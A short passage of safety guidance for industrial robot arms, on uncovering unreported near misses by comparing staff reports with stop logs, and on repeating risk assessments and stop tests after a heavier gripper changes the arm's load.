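Unreported near misses are harder to find, but comparing the staff's reports with the filter's log can reveal them. If the filter recorded twelve emergency stops with a hand within 10 cm and the staff reported none, the staff may fear blame or have come to see such stops as normal. Supervisors should thank people for reports and never count those reports against a team's output.

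A changed tool or load can invalidate the tests even if the software stays the same. A gripper that is 500 grams heavier, held 80 cm from the shoulder joint, adds about 4 newton-metres to the torque needed to hold the arm level. If the arm makes the same short test motion before every session, the motor readings will show the extra weight. The engineer must then repeat the risk assessment and the stop tests, because a heavier arm may need longer to stop and can hit harder at the same speed.
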